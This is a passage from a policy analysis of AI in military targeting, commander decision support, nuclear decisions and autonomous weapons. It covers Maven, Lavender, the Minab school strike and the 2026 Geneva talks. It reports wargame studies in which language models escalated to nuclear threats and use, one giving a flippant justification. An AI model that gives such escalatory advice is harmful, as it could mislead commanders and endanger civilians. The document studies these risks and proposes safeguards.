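These accounts are compatible. People may have created the false entry and kept renewing it, Maven may have recommended it along with hundreds of others, and staff may have assumed that Maven would catch any errors. The software would then have presented a human error as a new recommendation.

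Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". This is the reverse of automation bias, because people ignored a correct warning from a machine. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November.

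| | Lavender and the Gospel | US targeting in Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Established | The IDF uses both tools. One suggests objects to analysts and the other links records about people | US forces used Maven in a campaign that, by the White House's count, struck over 13,000 targets in 38 days. A strike hit a school in Minab |
| Reported | 37,000 people marked, a 10% error rate, checks lasting seconds, and high permitted civilian deaths | An outdated entry led to the school strike, and commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence |
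| Disputed | Whether Lavender predicts who is a fighter, and whether staff checked its results properly | Whether AI contributed to the school strike, and how |

### Requirements for target lists

**A named senior commander should set the threshold and answer for it, not a programmer or whoever last changed the settings.** In the example above, lowering the threshold added 19,600 non-fighters to the list, which is a bigger decision than approving any single strike. Before signing, the commander should see how many correct and incorrect names to expect at several thresholds, based on tests from the area where the force will use the software.

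If the reporting on Lavender is right, such a record would show who accepted a 10% error rate and what they thought it meant. The requirement would probably not have helped in the Minab case, where the problem was a false database entry rather than a borderline score.

Every important claim in a target file should link to the original evidence and show its date. For example, "naval facility" would become "naval facility, according to an image from seven years ago". The images used for Minab were that old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A language model's summary should include the same links.

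Tracing the evidence for a target will not uncover evidence against it that is stored in another system, such as the analyst's 2019 note about the school. Target files therefore also need a place for objections, and each objection should stay attached until a named person resolves it. Kaine (2026), a US senator, asked the defence secretary in July what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and how staff review the target afterwards.

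**Independent corroboration.** Suppose a force keeps a name on its list only if a second source also identifies the person as a fighter. If that source does so for 90% of the fighters and, by chance, 5% of the non-fighters, the list falls from 27,800 names to 16,690 and the share of non-fighters falls from 35% to about 3%. If the second source instead draws on the same phone records and repeats half of the software's mistakes, the share falls only to 23%, even though every remaining name has two sources.

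The IDF's rule does not clearly guarantee that analysts check a Habsora suggestion against independent sources. They must examine the sources behind the suggestion, but need additional ones only "to the extent additional sources are relevant". An analyst could apparently comply by reviewing only the sources the software used. A better rule would require at least one source that the software did not use and that could have contradicted its suggestion.

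The Minab case shows how repeated review differs from corroboration. Staff reviewed the site several times, according to The Decoder, but nobody corrected the database. A search outside military systems would have helped more. Albergotti notes that even Iranian business listings included the school.

Just before a strike, reviewers should check again what the place is used for now, as well as whether the coordinates are right. Albergotti reports that reviewers would normally have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but that without comparing new images with older ones they had little reason to doubt the entry. The visible changes included separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017, according to an analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

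When the target is a person, the check must establish that they are the right person, are still a fighter and are at the location. It must also establish who else is there. A phone signal from an apartment is weak evidence on all of these points, since a fighter's brother may be carrying the phone. If staff cannot complete the check, the force should hold off on the strike.

Old entries should drop off a target list automatically and return only after someone has checked them. The US military's target-development platform already had alerts telling staff to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Commanders could bypass those alerts, so adding more is not enough. If a commander insists on an exception to the automatic removal, it should cover only one named target, so that nobody can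 dismiss many warnings at once.

The time limit should depend on how easily a site's use can change. A missile silo might stay a valid target for years, but a building next to a residential street might need a new check every month. Commanders may object that strict limits would empty their target lists just as a war begins. The Decoder reports that some of the target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

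Renewing expired entries is manageable, however. If 400 of 1,000 planned targets had expired and each took half an hour to check, 20 analysts could check them all in one ten-hour day. An attacker that has spent years compiling a list and chooses when to start the war can usually set aside a day for this beforehand.

The Yeshiva World reports that since the strike, the military and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts work out whether a building is in civilian use. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases by itself, so the same mistake may return unless someone fixes the original entry.

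**Minimum review standards.** A standard should list what a reviewer must establish, rather than only setting a minimum time. The check the officers described, confirming that a target is a man, would catch hardly any errors if the software had learned from male fighters and flagged mostly men. Reviewers should record who or what the target is, why the law permits an attack, what evidence points the other way, and when someone last checked. If they cannot answer, the candidate should come off the list.

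The United States could start by requiring *vetting*, a step in its targeting process that checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. The Decoder reports that vetting is optional and that it is unclear whether anyone did it before the Minab strike. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

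**There should be no output quotas**, because a quota effectively sets the threshold. If a commander demands 48,000 names from the software in the earlier example, staff can deliver them only by accepting a list that is 61% wrong. Subordinates could easily have treated the question attributed to Netanyahu as a quota, although it was not formally one.

This pressure may be greatest when good targets run out. O'Connor cites a report that Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Washington in July that the target list for Iran was mostly exhausted. Proper standards should sometimes lead to a short list, and a force should not penalise a targeting team for producing one. Commanders still need figures for planning, but they can count the targets staff have verified without setting a minimum.

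### Should software propose people at all?

All these requirements should be stricter for lists of people. A force could demand more evidence, let entries expire within days, and require a senior officer to approve each name. It could also ban such lists.

The statistics above support a ban, but they depend on the assumed numbers. If the software wrongly flagged only 0.01% of non-fighters, the list would include 98 of them among 18,098 names. Such a rate would be hard to prove because a force would need to know independently who thousands of people really were, and it cannot learn this by counting everyone it kills from the list as a fighter. Even a correct entry can quickly become wrong, for example if the person leaves the group.

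Opponents of a ban can point out that armed forces made lists of people long before AI, often relying on informers with grudges. The IDF says its analysts must process vast amounts of data because Hamas has tens of thousands of fighters and tries to hide them among civilians. Without software, the analysts would miss some fighters who go on to kill people, or might make more mistakes.

A narrower ban would answer much of this objection. It would prohibit software from scoring a population and suggesting names that nobody had asked about, but allow it to search records about a person whom analysts had already identified from other evidence, such as footage of the person firing a rocket.

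This rule would forbid Lavender as the officers describe it but could permit the database that the IDF describes. Inspectors could also check compliance in the logs, whatever the army calls the software. One drawback is that some fighters who would otherwise be on the list would escape. The narrower ban is still the best option as long as no force can show what share of such a list is wrong.

### The case for speed and scale

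Most of these requirements slow targeting down, and armed forces have good reasons to want speed. A mobile rocket launcher may fire and leave before a slow headquarters can act. According to Al-Monitor, a speaker at a Palantir event argued that cutting the time between detection and strike from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. There is also far too much data for people to examine unaided. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

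Faster analysis could also protect civilians. Software could compare every planned target with recent images and public maps, which staff may not have time to do by hand, and might have found the Minab school in seconds. Lawfare likewise argues that the problem is a deeply flawed process for selecting targets rather than the presence of AI, and that the US military already has tools that could reduce civilian harm.

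But tools help prevent civilian harm only if armed forces choose to use them for that purpose. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, "so they don’t get them". Lewis also warned that AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up mistakes caused by unchallenged assumptions.

Striking more targets does not necessarily win a war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Iran was still attacking US forces almost nine months after the first strikes. This weakens the argument that wrongful strikes must be accepted to win quickly, though it doesn't prove that a slower campaign would have done better.

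Much of the argument for speed also applies only to targets that move. A launcher about to drive away may justify a shorter review, but a naval compound that has been on a list for years does not. Neither does the warehouse at the edge of town if nothing suggests that the rockets are about to be moved.

Palantir's figures suggest that there is time for better checks. According to Rudaw, its chief technology officer said that targeting 1,000 sites took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and that one person did the equivalent in two weeks in 2026. Assuming normal working days in 2003, the work per site fell from at least six days to about eight minutes, even if the person in 2026 worked ten hours every day. An hour of human checking per site would add 1,000 hours, about 2% of the lower estimate of analyst hours in 2003.

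## Human control over decision support for commanders

Once a warehouse is on the target list, the commander still has to decide whether to attack it, when and with what. Software can help with each decision. It can draft *courses of action* (alternative plans, such as striking tonight, blocking the road or watching for another day), match weapons to the target, estimate how many civilians each weapon would kill, and warn that the enemy is about to fire. Language models can condense a week of intelligence reports into a page or turn a commander's intentions into a draft order.

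Similar tools can advise leaders on whether to fight at all, for instance by interpreting an enemy's troop movements and suggesting a response. This advice is even harder to check, because a photograph can't show whether the enemy is bluffing.

### Maven and its language models in late 2026

The US military's main decision support tool is the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and other data on a digital map. Every American combatant command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In September 2026 James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said that Maven had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*,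 2026). The Pentagon also uses it for logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, a formal program with stable funding, by the end of September. Feinberg wrote in his memo that this would bring rigorous testing standards and clear accountability for performance (Bloomberg, 2026). Outsiders have little information to judge whether that promise is being kept. In November, experts urged the Pentagon's AI office, by then renamed the Super Intelligence Office, to share as much with the public as it used to (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

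Maven switched language models during the year. It used Anthropic's Claude in the Iran campaign. Anthropic wanted contract terms restricting uses associated with mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes" and then designated the company a supply chain risk. The two were still in court in September. That month the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that Maven had moved to other models "months ago". According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Michael added that users much preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok faster than both.

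Michael speaks for one side of that dispute, and neither popularity nor speed shows which model makes fewer mistakes. But Michael reasonably argues against relying on a single model, which might fall behind its rivals. Having several also lets staff put the same question to two of them. If the answers differ, someone should look into why. Agreement is less informative, because both models may have used the same mistaken report.

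### How advice can shape a decision

A commander who is free to reject every recommendation can still have little influence over the outcome if the software leaves out options. For example, it might offer three plans for attacking a warehouse: a large bomb tonight, a large bomb tomorrow or a helicopter raid. The commander chooses one without being shown the option to keep watching the building.

A fixed list of options can omit the answer a language model would otherwise give. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, had models choose from fixed responses to international crises, then repeated a sample of the questions with "None of the above" added. Models chose the new option in 12 of 64 answers on how far to escalate a crisis and in 14 of 24 on arms control. All 14 arms control answers proposed cooperating on certain conditions, but the original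 list had offered only cooperation or refusal. A staff officer who read only the first set of results would think the models had rejected arms control far more firmly than they had.

The order of the options also matters, because a busy reader starts at the top. Suppose a jet with a large bomb can reach the warehouse in 10 minutes, and a drone with a small missile in 50. The jet comes first if the screen sorts the options by time to strike, but the drone comes first if it sorts them by expected civilian deaths. Whoever chose the default setting, perhaps years earlier and without knowing about this warehouse, has influenced the decision.

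An estimate that leaves out uncertainty can make two very different situations look the same. Suppose the software estimates that a strike will kill three civilians. That could mean that three night guards are certainly inside. It could also mean an 80% chance that the building next door is empty and a 20% chance that 15 people are sleeping there, which averages three. In the second case, the commander should find out who is next door before deciding, but wouldn't know to do so from the estimate alone.

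Commanders can also lose access to the underlying data, often through successive summaries. For example, an analyst summarises 40 reports, a language model summarises the analyst's work for a briefing, and an aide shortens the briefing. If each step keeps 90% of the caveats, about 27% of them are lost before the briefing reaches the commander, even if nobody makes an obvious mistake. The commander could still ask for the original reports, but only if they are accessible and something in the summary looks doubtful.

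No one knows how strongly these effects influence real commanders. Jensen and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether models' tendencies change their users' decisions. The experiments on radiologists suggest that the effect will be greatest when the advice is hard to check, as most advice about an enemy's intentions is.

### Escalation in wargames

Researchers have studied AI advice mostly by having language models play national leaders in simulated crises. In the best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the same model played all eight fictional countries in each run. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in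 three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination. They scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the peaceful scenario, nuclear actions made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's actions. The rate was about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. The reason that version generated for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." Developers don't normally release a model in that state, and newer models have long since replaced all five, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest.

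Simple changes to a model's settings or instructions can reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of the game with one small model. Turning down its *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its answers are, cut its average escalation score by 48%. Adding a short instruction to consider ways to de-escalate cut the score by 57%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

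If fewer than 50 words can more than halve a model's escalation, as Elbaum and Panter found, whoever writes a headquarters' standard instructions has considerable influence over the model's advice, and other wording might make that advice more escalatory. A lower escalation score does not necessarily mean better advice. As Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, the game did not measure whether countries achieved their aims, and a country that surrendered every time would score very well.

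#### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three more recent models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one.

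At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, so threats seldom worked.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
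| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading on its own because GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice only when the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear action into a full exchange. Gemini chose all-out war the one time it reached it.

The rules also rewarded escalation. Whichever side took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that conceded would usually lose territory, and it could infer this from the results of earlier turns. The 95% figure therefore shows what models did under these incentives, without penalties that escalation brings in real crises. The game also had no human players for comparison. People might have escalated under these rules too, though probably less often.

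The effect of deadlines is more worrying. GPT-5.2 seldom went beyond threats in games without a deadline, and it lost every one of those games against another model. When there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six games out of eight. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change. Even so, a headquarters that tested GPT-5.2 only in exercises without deadlines would have thought it a cautious adviser.

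#### One question at a time

Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, avoided the scoring problem by asking separate questions with no winner. They wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt to eight models five times. In the escalation scenarios, models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

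Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of these answers chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Nuclear use itself stayed below 2% for every model. Payne's 95% is higher partly because it counts whole games, which averaged about 31 choices across both sides. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once. The scoring rules, the opponents and the deadlines may explain much of the remaining difference.

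The answers also varied between runs: all five runs of the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases they gave a mix of nuclear and non-nuclear answers. A commander who asked once would see only one answer, probably with a fluent justification, and would not know that another run might contradict it.

The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising and which language they reasoned in. On average, models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. The effect of language is harder to defend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese rather than English.

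#### From the games to a headquarters

None of these experiments tested Maven or any other fielded system. A military tool has its own instructions, documents and safeguards, and Jensen and colleagues warn that it may behave differently from the underlying model. Staff are also more likely to ask for a summary of enemy movements than for a decision on nuclear war, and several people would normally discuss the answer. The rates in these studies therefore cannot predict how often a real headquarters would receive reckless advice.

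It is unreasonable to assume that a new model will advise as the old one did. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, the patterns of answers differed significantly between the two models in 27 of the 28 possible pairs. After the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven, its staff could no longer rely on anything they had learned about Claude's tendencies to predict the system's advice.

Human advisers also disagree, change their minds and sometimes recommend disastrous wars, but a commander usually knows which colonel tends to be aggressive and can consult a different one. Few studies compare models with people, though Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame in which models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts.

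### Requirements for advisory systems

The Geneva talks concern weapons, so requirements for advisory software will probably have to come from national policy for now. Five such requirements would address most of the problems above.

Before fielding a tool, a force should write down which questions staff may ask it, with which data and which version of the model. A planning tool might be approved for comparing convoy routes but barred from advising on whether to cross a border. Without such limits, a tool's uses spread beyond its original purpose. Maven became known for targeting and now helps with budgets, and another tool could just as easily move from routine work to more dangerous uses.

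The dispute with Anthropic was about whether a supplier may impose limits. A force can reject a supplier's limits and still need its own, because "all lawful purposes" is too broad to serve as a limit. For example, a commander can lawfully ask a language model whether the enemy is bluffing and act on the first answer.

**Visible sources and uncertainty.** As with target files, each important claim should link to dated evidence. When asked for a recommendation, the software should also answer the same question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and show how the answers varied. Reporting that three runs favoured a threat and two favoured talks is much more useful than giving one confident paragraph. Lowering the model's temperature setting would make the runs agree more often, but could hide the model's uncertainty instead of resolving it.

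Consistency does not guarantee good advice either. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

Staff should prepare at least one alternative plan without the software, and the final list should always include waiting or not attacking. Planners have long known how to make a favoured plan look good by presenting it beside two terrible ones, and software could do the same by accident. The person who writes the alternative should therefore believe it could work and present it to the commander directly. There may be no time for this in an emergency, so staff should prepare alternatives in advance for the situations they expect.

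A trained analyst should estimate civilian harm before seeing the software's figure. The analyst may use blast tables and maps, but should not start from the software's count of people in the buildings. If the analyst expects 12 deaths and the software predicts 3, the analyst should find out why the figures differ rather than average them. The analyst may know about a family in the basement, or the software may have newer images showing that the family has left. The commander should see both figures and the explanation for the difference.

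This takes time, and a force may want to skip it when the target is a tank in an empty desert. It should be compulsory wherever civilians might be present.

Officers should be free to reject a computer's recommendation without penalty. Few commanders would openly punish an officer for doing so, but small pressures can have the same effect. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a two-page memo, tired officers will accept it. An equally short explanation should be enough for either choice, and nobody's performance rating should depend on how often they agree with the software.

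Superiors can also pressure staff to use AI. One US official with access to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general portal for language models, told Vincent that staff who bring in work they have not run through AI at least once "don't get to come into my office". The official wanted people to learn a new skill, and the order is harmless for a routine memo. But when the work is an assessment of enemy intentions, the order prevents anyone in the office from offering a view formed without the software.

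Officers should be free to disagree with the software, but they can be wrong when they do. The crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification, and 290 people died. Commanders should therefore be able to ask why an officer overruled the software, provided they ask equally often why an officer followed it.

For most advice, a missing alternative is the hardest of these problems to notice, because commanders can question a doubtful figure on the screen but not a plan they haven't seen.

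### Nuclear decisions

Nuclear decisions need the strictest rules because a mistake could kill millions of people and nobody could reverse it. Nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so there is no real case to test the AI's advice against. A leader who believes that missiles are on their way may also have only minutes to decide.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political and included no means of verification. In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues still counted both countries among the seven nuclear-armed states that had made some version of this commitment, along with Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two nuclear-armed states, Israel and North Korea, had not.

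These commitments are valuable but narrow. They rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, which few people openly propose. They would not prevent a leader from ordering a strike because of a mistaken AI assessment, since a human would still have made the decision.

American law has a similar gap. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. That principle applies after the president has decided, and the act says much less about the advice that informs the decision. The White House's 2024 framework went further by requiring a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the decision as well as executing it, but it is almost certainly no longer in force.

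The gap matters particularly in the United States, where the president alone has the authority to order a nuclear attack. Advisers can object, but the president does not need their agreement. If the same faulty assessment reaches the president and all the advisers, the advisers may have no reason to object.

A sensible rule would forbid software from recommending whether to use nuclear weapons and from ranking nuclear options. It should also cover nuclear threats, which can start the exchange they were meant to prevent. Language models chose nuclear threats far more often than nuclear use, and Jensen and colleagues warn that tools that suggest threats so readily could make them seem more normal.

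Software could still help to detect launches, as long as people can see the separate evidence behind an alarm. Suppose heat-sensing satellites produce ten false alarms a year, and a radar wrongly confirms 1% of them. If the two fail independently, both will report the same false attack about once in ten years. That is far better than either sensor alone, but still too often to justify launching on their warning. A program that merges the two signals into a single "attack: 94% likely" could remove this protection, because the president would not know whether the radar had detected anything.

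Critics of such a ban can argue that it would leave a president with less help when it is most needed, while an enemy uses AI to decide faster. Speed matters for detecting an attack and telling the president about it, but much less for the decision to retaliate if some of the country's forces, such as missile submarines, would survive a first strike. A country in that position can wait for better evidence. A deadline also changed GPT-5.2 from a cautious player into one that used nuclear weapons in every game.

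The ban would be hard to enforce where a language model's influence is indirect. An adviser may remember a conclusion from a summary of an intelligence report without knowing that a model wrote the summary months earlier. Officials could reduce this risk by labelling text that a model wrote and keeping it out of the briefing for a nuclear decision unless a named analyst has checked it against the original reports.

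## Human control over weapons that select and attack targets

A person who checks a target file judges a particular warehouse, person or launcher, whereas a person who activates an autonomous weapon approves a description, such as "rocket launchers in this valley until noon". The weapon then finds the objects that fit the description, and nobody knows at the time of approval which objects those will be.

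Many of the usual checks then cannot be made, because there is no target yet. Reviewers have no file to read, and analysts cannot estimate the civilian harm at one address, so they have to consider every place where a launcher might appear. A commander might approve an attack on a launcher in an empty field and refuse one on a launcher beside a clinic, but the weapon will treat the two alike unless it can recognise a clinic.

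The commander therefore has to control the weapon mainly by setting limits in advance. A sensible rule is to set them so that the commander could accept an attack on anything the weapon is likely to classify as a launcher, anywhere in the area and at any time before the mission ends. If the clinic makes that impossible, the commander can move the boundary, shorten the mission, or assign someone to monitor the weapon with the ability to stop it.

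### Which weapons the September description covers

On 4 September 2026, the expert group in Geneva adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus. Under paragraph 25, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and other technology "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target with deadly results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The international lawyer Aurel Sari analyses this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

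Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that the group understood the paragraph to cover systems based on what they can do, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The group had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. A ship's gun designed only to shoot down missiles would therefore seem to be covered, because it could also shoot down an airliner. A literal reading would also cover a Patriot battery in manual mode, because the crew could switch it to automatic.

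The chair also explained how specifically a person must choose targets for a weapon to fall outside the description. Choosing a category, such as tanks, is not enough if the weapon then selects which tanks to attack. It appears to be enough if the people planning the attack have chosen a specific group, such as a particular formation. For example, an order to attack "the six tanks now crossing the bridge" would identify a specific group, but an order to attack "any tanks near the bridge" would not.

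#### Does it cover sensors and advisory software?

Earlier drafts required the parts of the system to be "functionally integrated". Sari reads this as limiting the description to parts that a weapon needs to work. On that reading, a weather station that may help a missile battery would be excluded, because the battery can fire without it. The chair said that "operating together" has the same meaning but that delegations were less likely to interpret it in different ways.

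Sari doubts this, because parts can work together much more loosely. In a military network, one sensor might spot a vehicle, a program elsewhere might classify it, and whichever drone is closest might attack it. The combination could change from one attack to the next, so nobody could list its parts in advance.

The word "capable" broadens the description further. Sari argues that, read literally, it could make a sensor or analysis program part of an autonomous weapon merely because the sensor or program might contribute to such an attack. States might then have to give it the legal review that a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires for new weapons. Sari says it is unclear whether the group intended this.

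The description "weapons that select and attack targets" should not cover a system like Maven when a person has to accept each proposed target and order the strike, because that person intervenes between the software and the weapon. But if a headquarters sent the same software's detections straight to armed drones, the satellite feed, the image-recognition model and the drones would together identify, select and attack targets, and an error in any of them could kill someone.

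In most cases, armed forces could decide what counts as part of a weapon system by checking how the software connects to the weapon. If a target's location can pass from the software to the weapon without anyone approving it, they should treat everything along that route as one weapon system. If a single setting could remove the approval step, they should assume that someone will eventually change it and apply the stricter rules from the start. This would cover some advisory software but not a weather station, which doesn't help to choose targets.

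### From the drafts to the agreed elements

The group worked from a "rolling text" that the chair revised repeatedly. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, was provisional, on the understanding that no part was settled until everything was. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists a draft final report dated 7 July 2026 and a revised draft dated 3 September, the day before the adoption.

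The ICRC's August paper, *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, describes much of the July draft, as does Human Rights Watch's 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) record the final week's debate.

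| Provision | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Human judgement and control, which need not be constant or direct | Changed: the agreed elements refer to "control and human judgment" |
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Included | Included | The chair's proposals kept them. The agreed elements contain measures of control |
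| Limit on the number of engagements | Included | Included | The chair proposed deleting it, and several delegations asked for it back |
| Changes to the mission | The system may not change it significantly without a person | Only a person may change it | The chair proposed allowing changes that a person makes or authorises |
| Restriction to military objects | Included | Deleted | The ICRC asked for a stricter version. The chair's list of changes on 3 September did not include one |
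| Ban on making, stockpiling or transferring systems that cannot comply with IHL | Included, with an exception for training and countermeasures | Included | The chair deleted it on 3 September |

Only the first row gives agreed wording in its last column. According to the United Nations transcript, when the chair presented the result to the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, he or she mentioned a requirement of control and human judgement and "relevant measures", but did not list the measures. The proposals from earlier in the week show what delegations were arguing about, not what they finally accepted.

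The chair removed an important paragraph on making and transferring weapons because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address the transfer and diversion of such weapons. Without such a provision, the elements focus on how armies use weapons and give less guidance to governments deciding whether to sell them.

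Israel supported changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment" because the older phrase could suggest continuous human control over the weapon. Pakistan worried that "control" without "human" before it might include a machine controlling itself. The chair's accompanying proposal partly addressed this concern by specifying that people exercise the control, whether directly or indirectly.

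A harder dispute concerned what people must do after activation. The chair proposed that people could exercise control indirectly "provided they determine", from the attack's expected effects, that the use would comply with the law. Pakistan objected that a commander could satisfy this requirement in good faith yet be unable to restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway added that attackers must take constant care and reassess when circumstances change. Israel had the opposite concern, that the sentence might require a separate human determination for every use.

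Norway and Pakistan had the better argument for missions in which the facts are likely to change. Suppose a commander correctly determines at 10:00 that a valley contains only soldiers, and the first refugees arrive at 10:40. Despite the commander's care, the refugees are at risk unless someone can act on the new information or the mission has already ended.

#### Requirements or examples?

Delegations also disagreed about whether an army must apply all the measures. Israel called them practical tools for particular situations, and Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. The ICRC replied that all of them are necessary for every autonomous weapon, although the details vary. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" could turn safeguards into options. The chair proposed introducing the list without calling the measures either mandatory or optional, which Norway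 thought was clever.

Even on the ICRC's reading, the measures would not set a maximum area or duration, as the ICRC told the group. An army could limit a weapon to one province for one month and claim to have complied. Making the measures mandatory would at least force someone to choose and defend a limit, but the protection would depend on how strict that limit was.

The elements are not law. According to the United Nations transcript, France and Portugal reminded the other delegations on 3 September that they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Switzerland called that day's draft the minimum basis for moving forward. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the adopted report does not fully reflect the group's progress but is good enough to start negotiations.

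### How each limit works

Limits on *target type* restrict what the weapon may attack, for example to tanks or radars. But the weapon attacks whatever its sensors and software classify as a tank, so an order to attack only tanks does not protect a farmer whose tractor the software mistakes for one. A limit to objects that don't resemble anything civilian, such as missiles in flight, is much stronger than a limit to "military trucks".

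Limits on *area* keep the weapon inside a boundary, and limits on *duration* end its mission after a set time. Suppose a weapon searches for military trucks, and civilian trucks that match its target profile appear at a rate of 0.05 per square kilometre per hour. Over 10 square kilometres and two hours, it would encounter an average of 0.05 × 10 × 2 = 1 such truck. If the trucks arrive at random, the chance of encountering at least one is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. Halving both the area and the time cuts the average to 0.25 and the chance to 22%.

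| Area searched | Duration | Average number of matching civilian trucks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 square kilometres | 2 hours | 1 | 63% |
| 5 square kilometres | 2 hours | 0.5 | 39% |
| 5 square kilometres | 1 hour | 0.25 | 22% |
| 1 square kilometre | 30 minutes | 0.025 | 2.5% |

These figures are useful only if the commander has a recent estimate of civilian traffic. If an order to evacuate a nearby town multiplies the traffic by ten, the smallest mission in the table becomes as risky as the one above it.

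A weapon on a smaller mission also encounters fewer military targets. Suppose military trucks appear three times as often as civilian ones. On average, the weapon encounters three military trucks and one civilian truck on the largest mission, and 0.75 and 0.25 on the mission with half the area and half the time. In both cases, one in four of the trucks it could attack is civilian. An army that made up for the missed targets by flying four times as many of the smaller missions would put just as many civilians at risk.

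Choosing the area well is more valuable than just shrinking it. Suppose one road carries 80% of the civilian trucks but 20% of the military ones. If the commander excludes that road from the largest mission, the weapon meets 2.4 military trucks and 0.2 civilian trucks on average. The civilian share of the trucks it meets falls from 25% to about 8%, and the army loses only a fifth of its targets.

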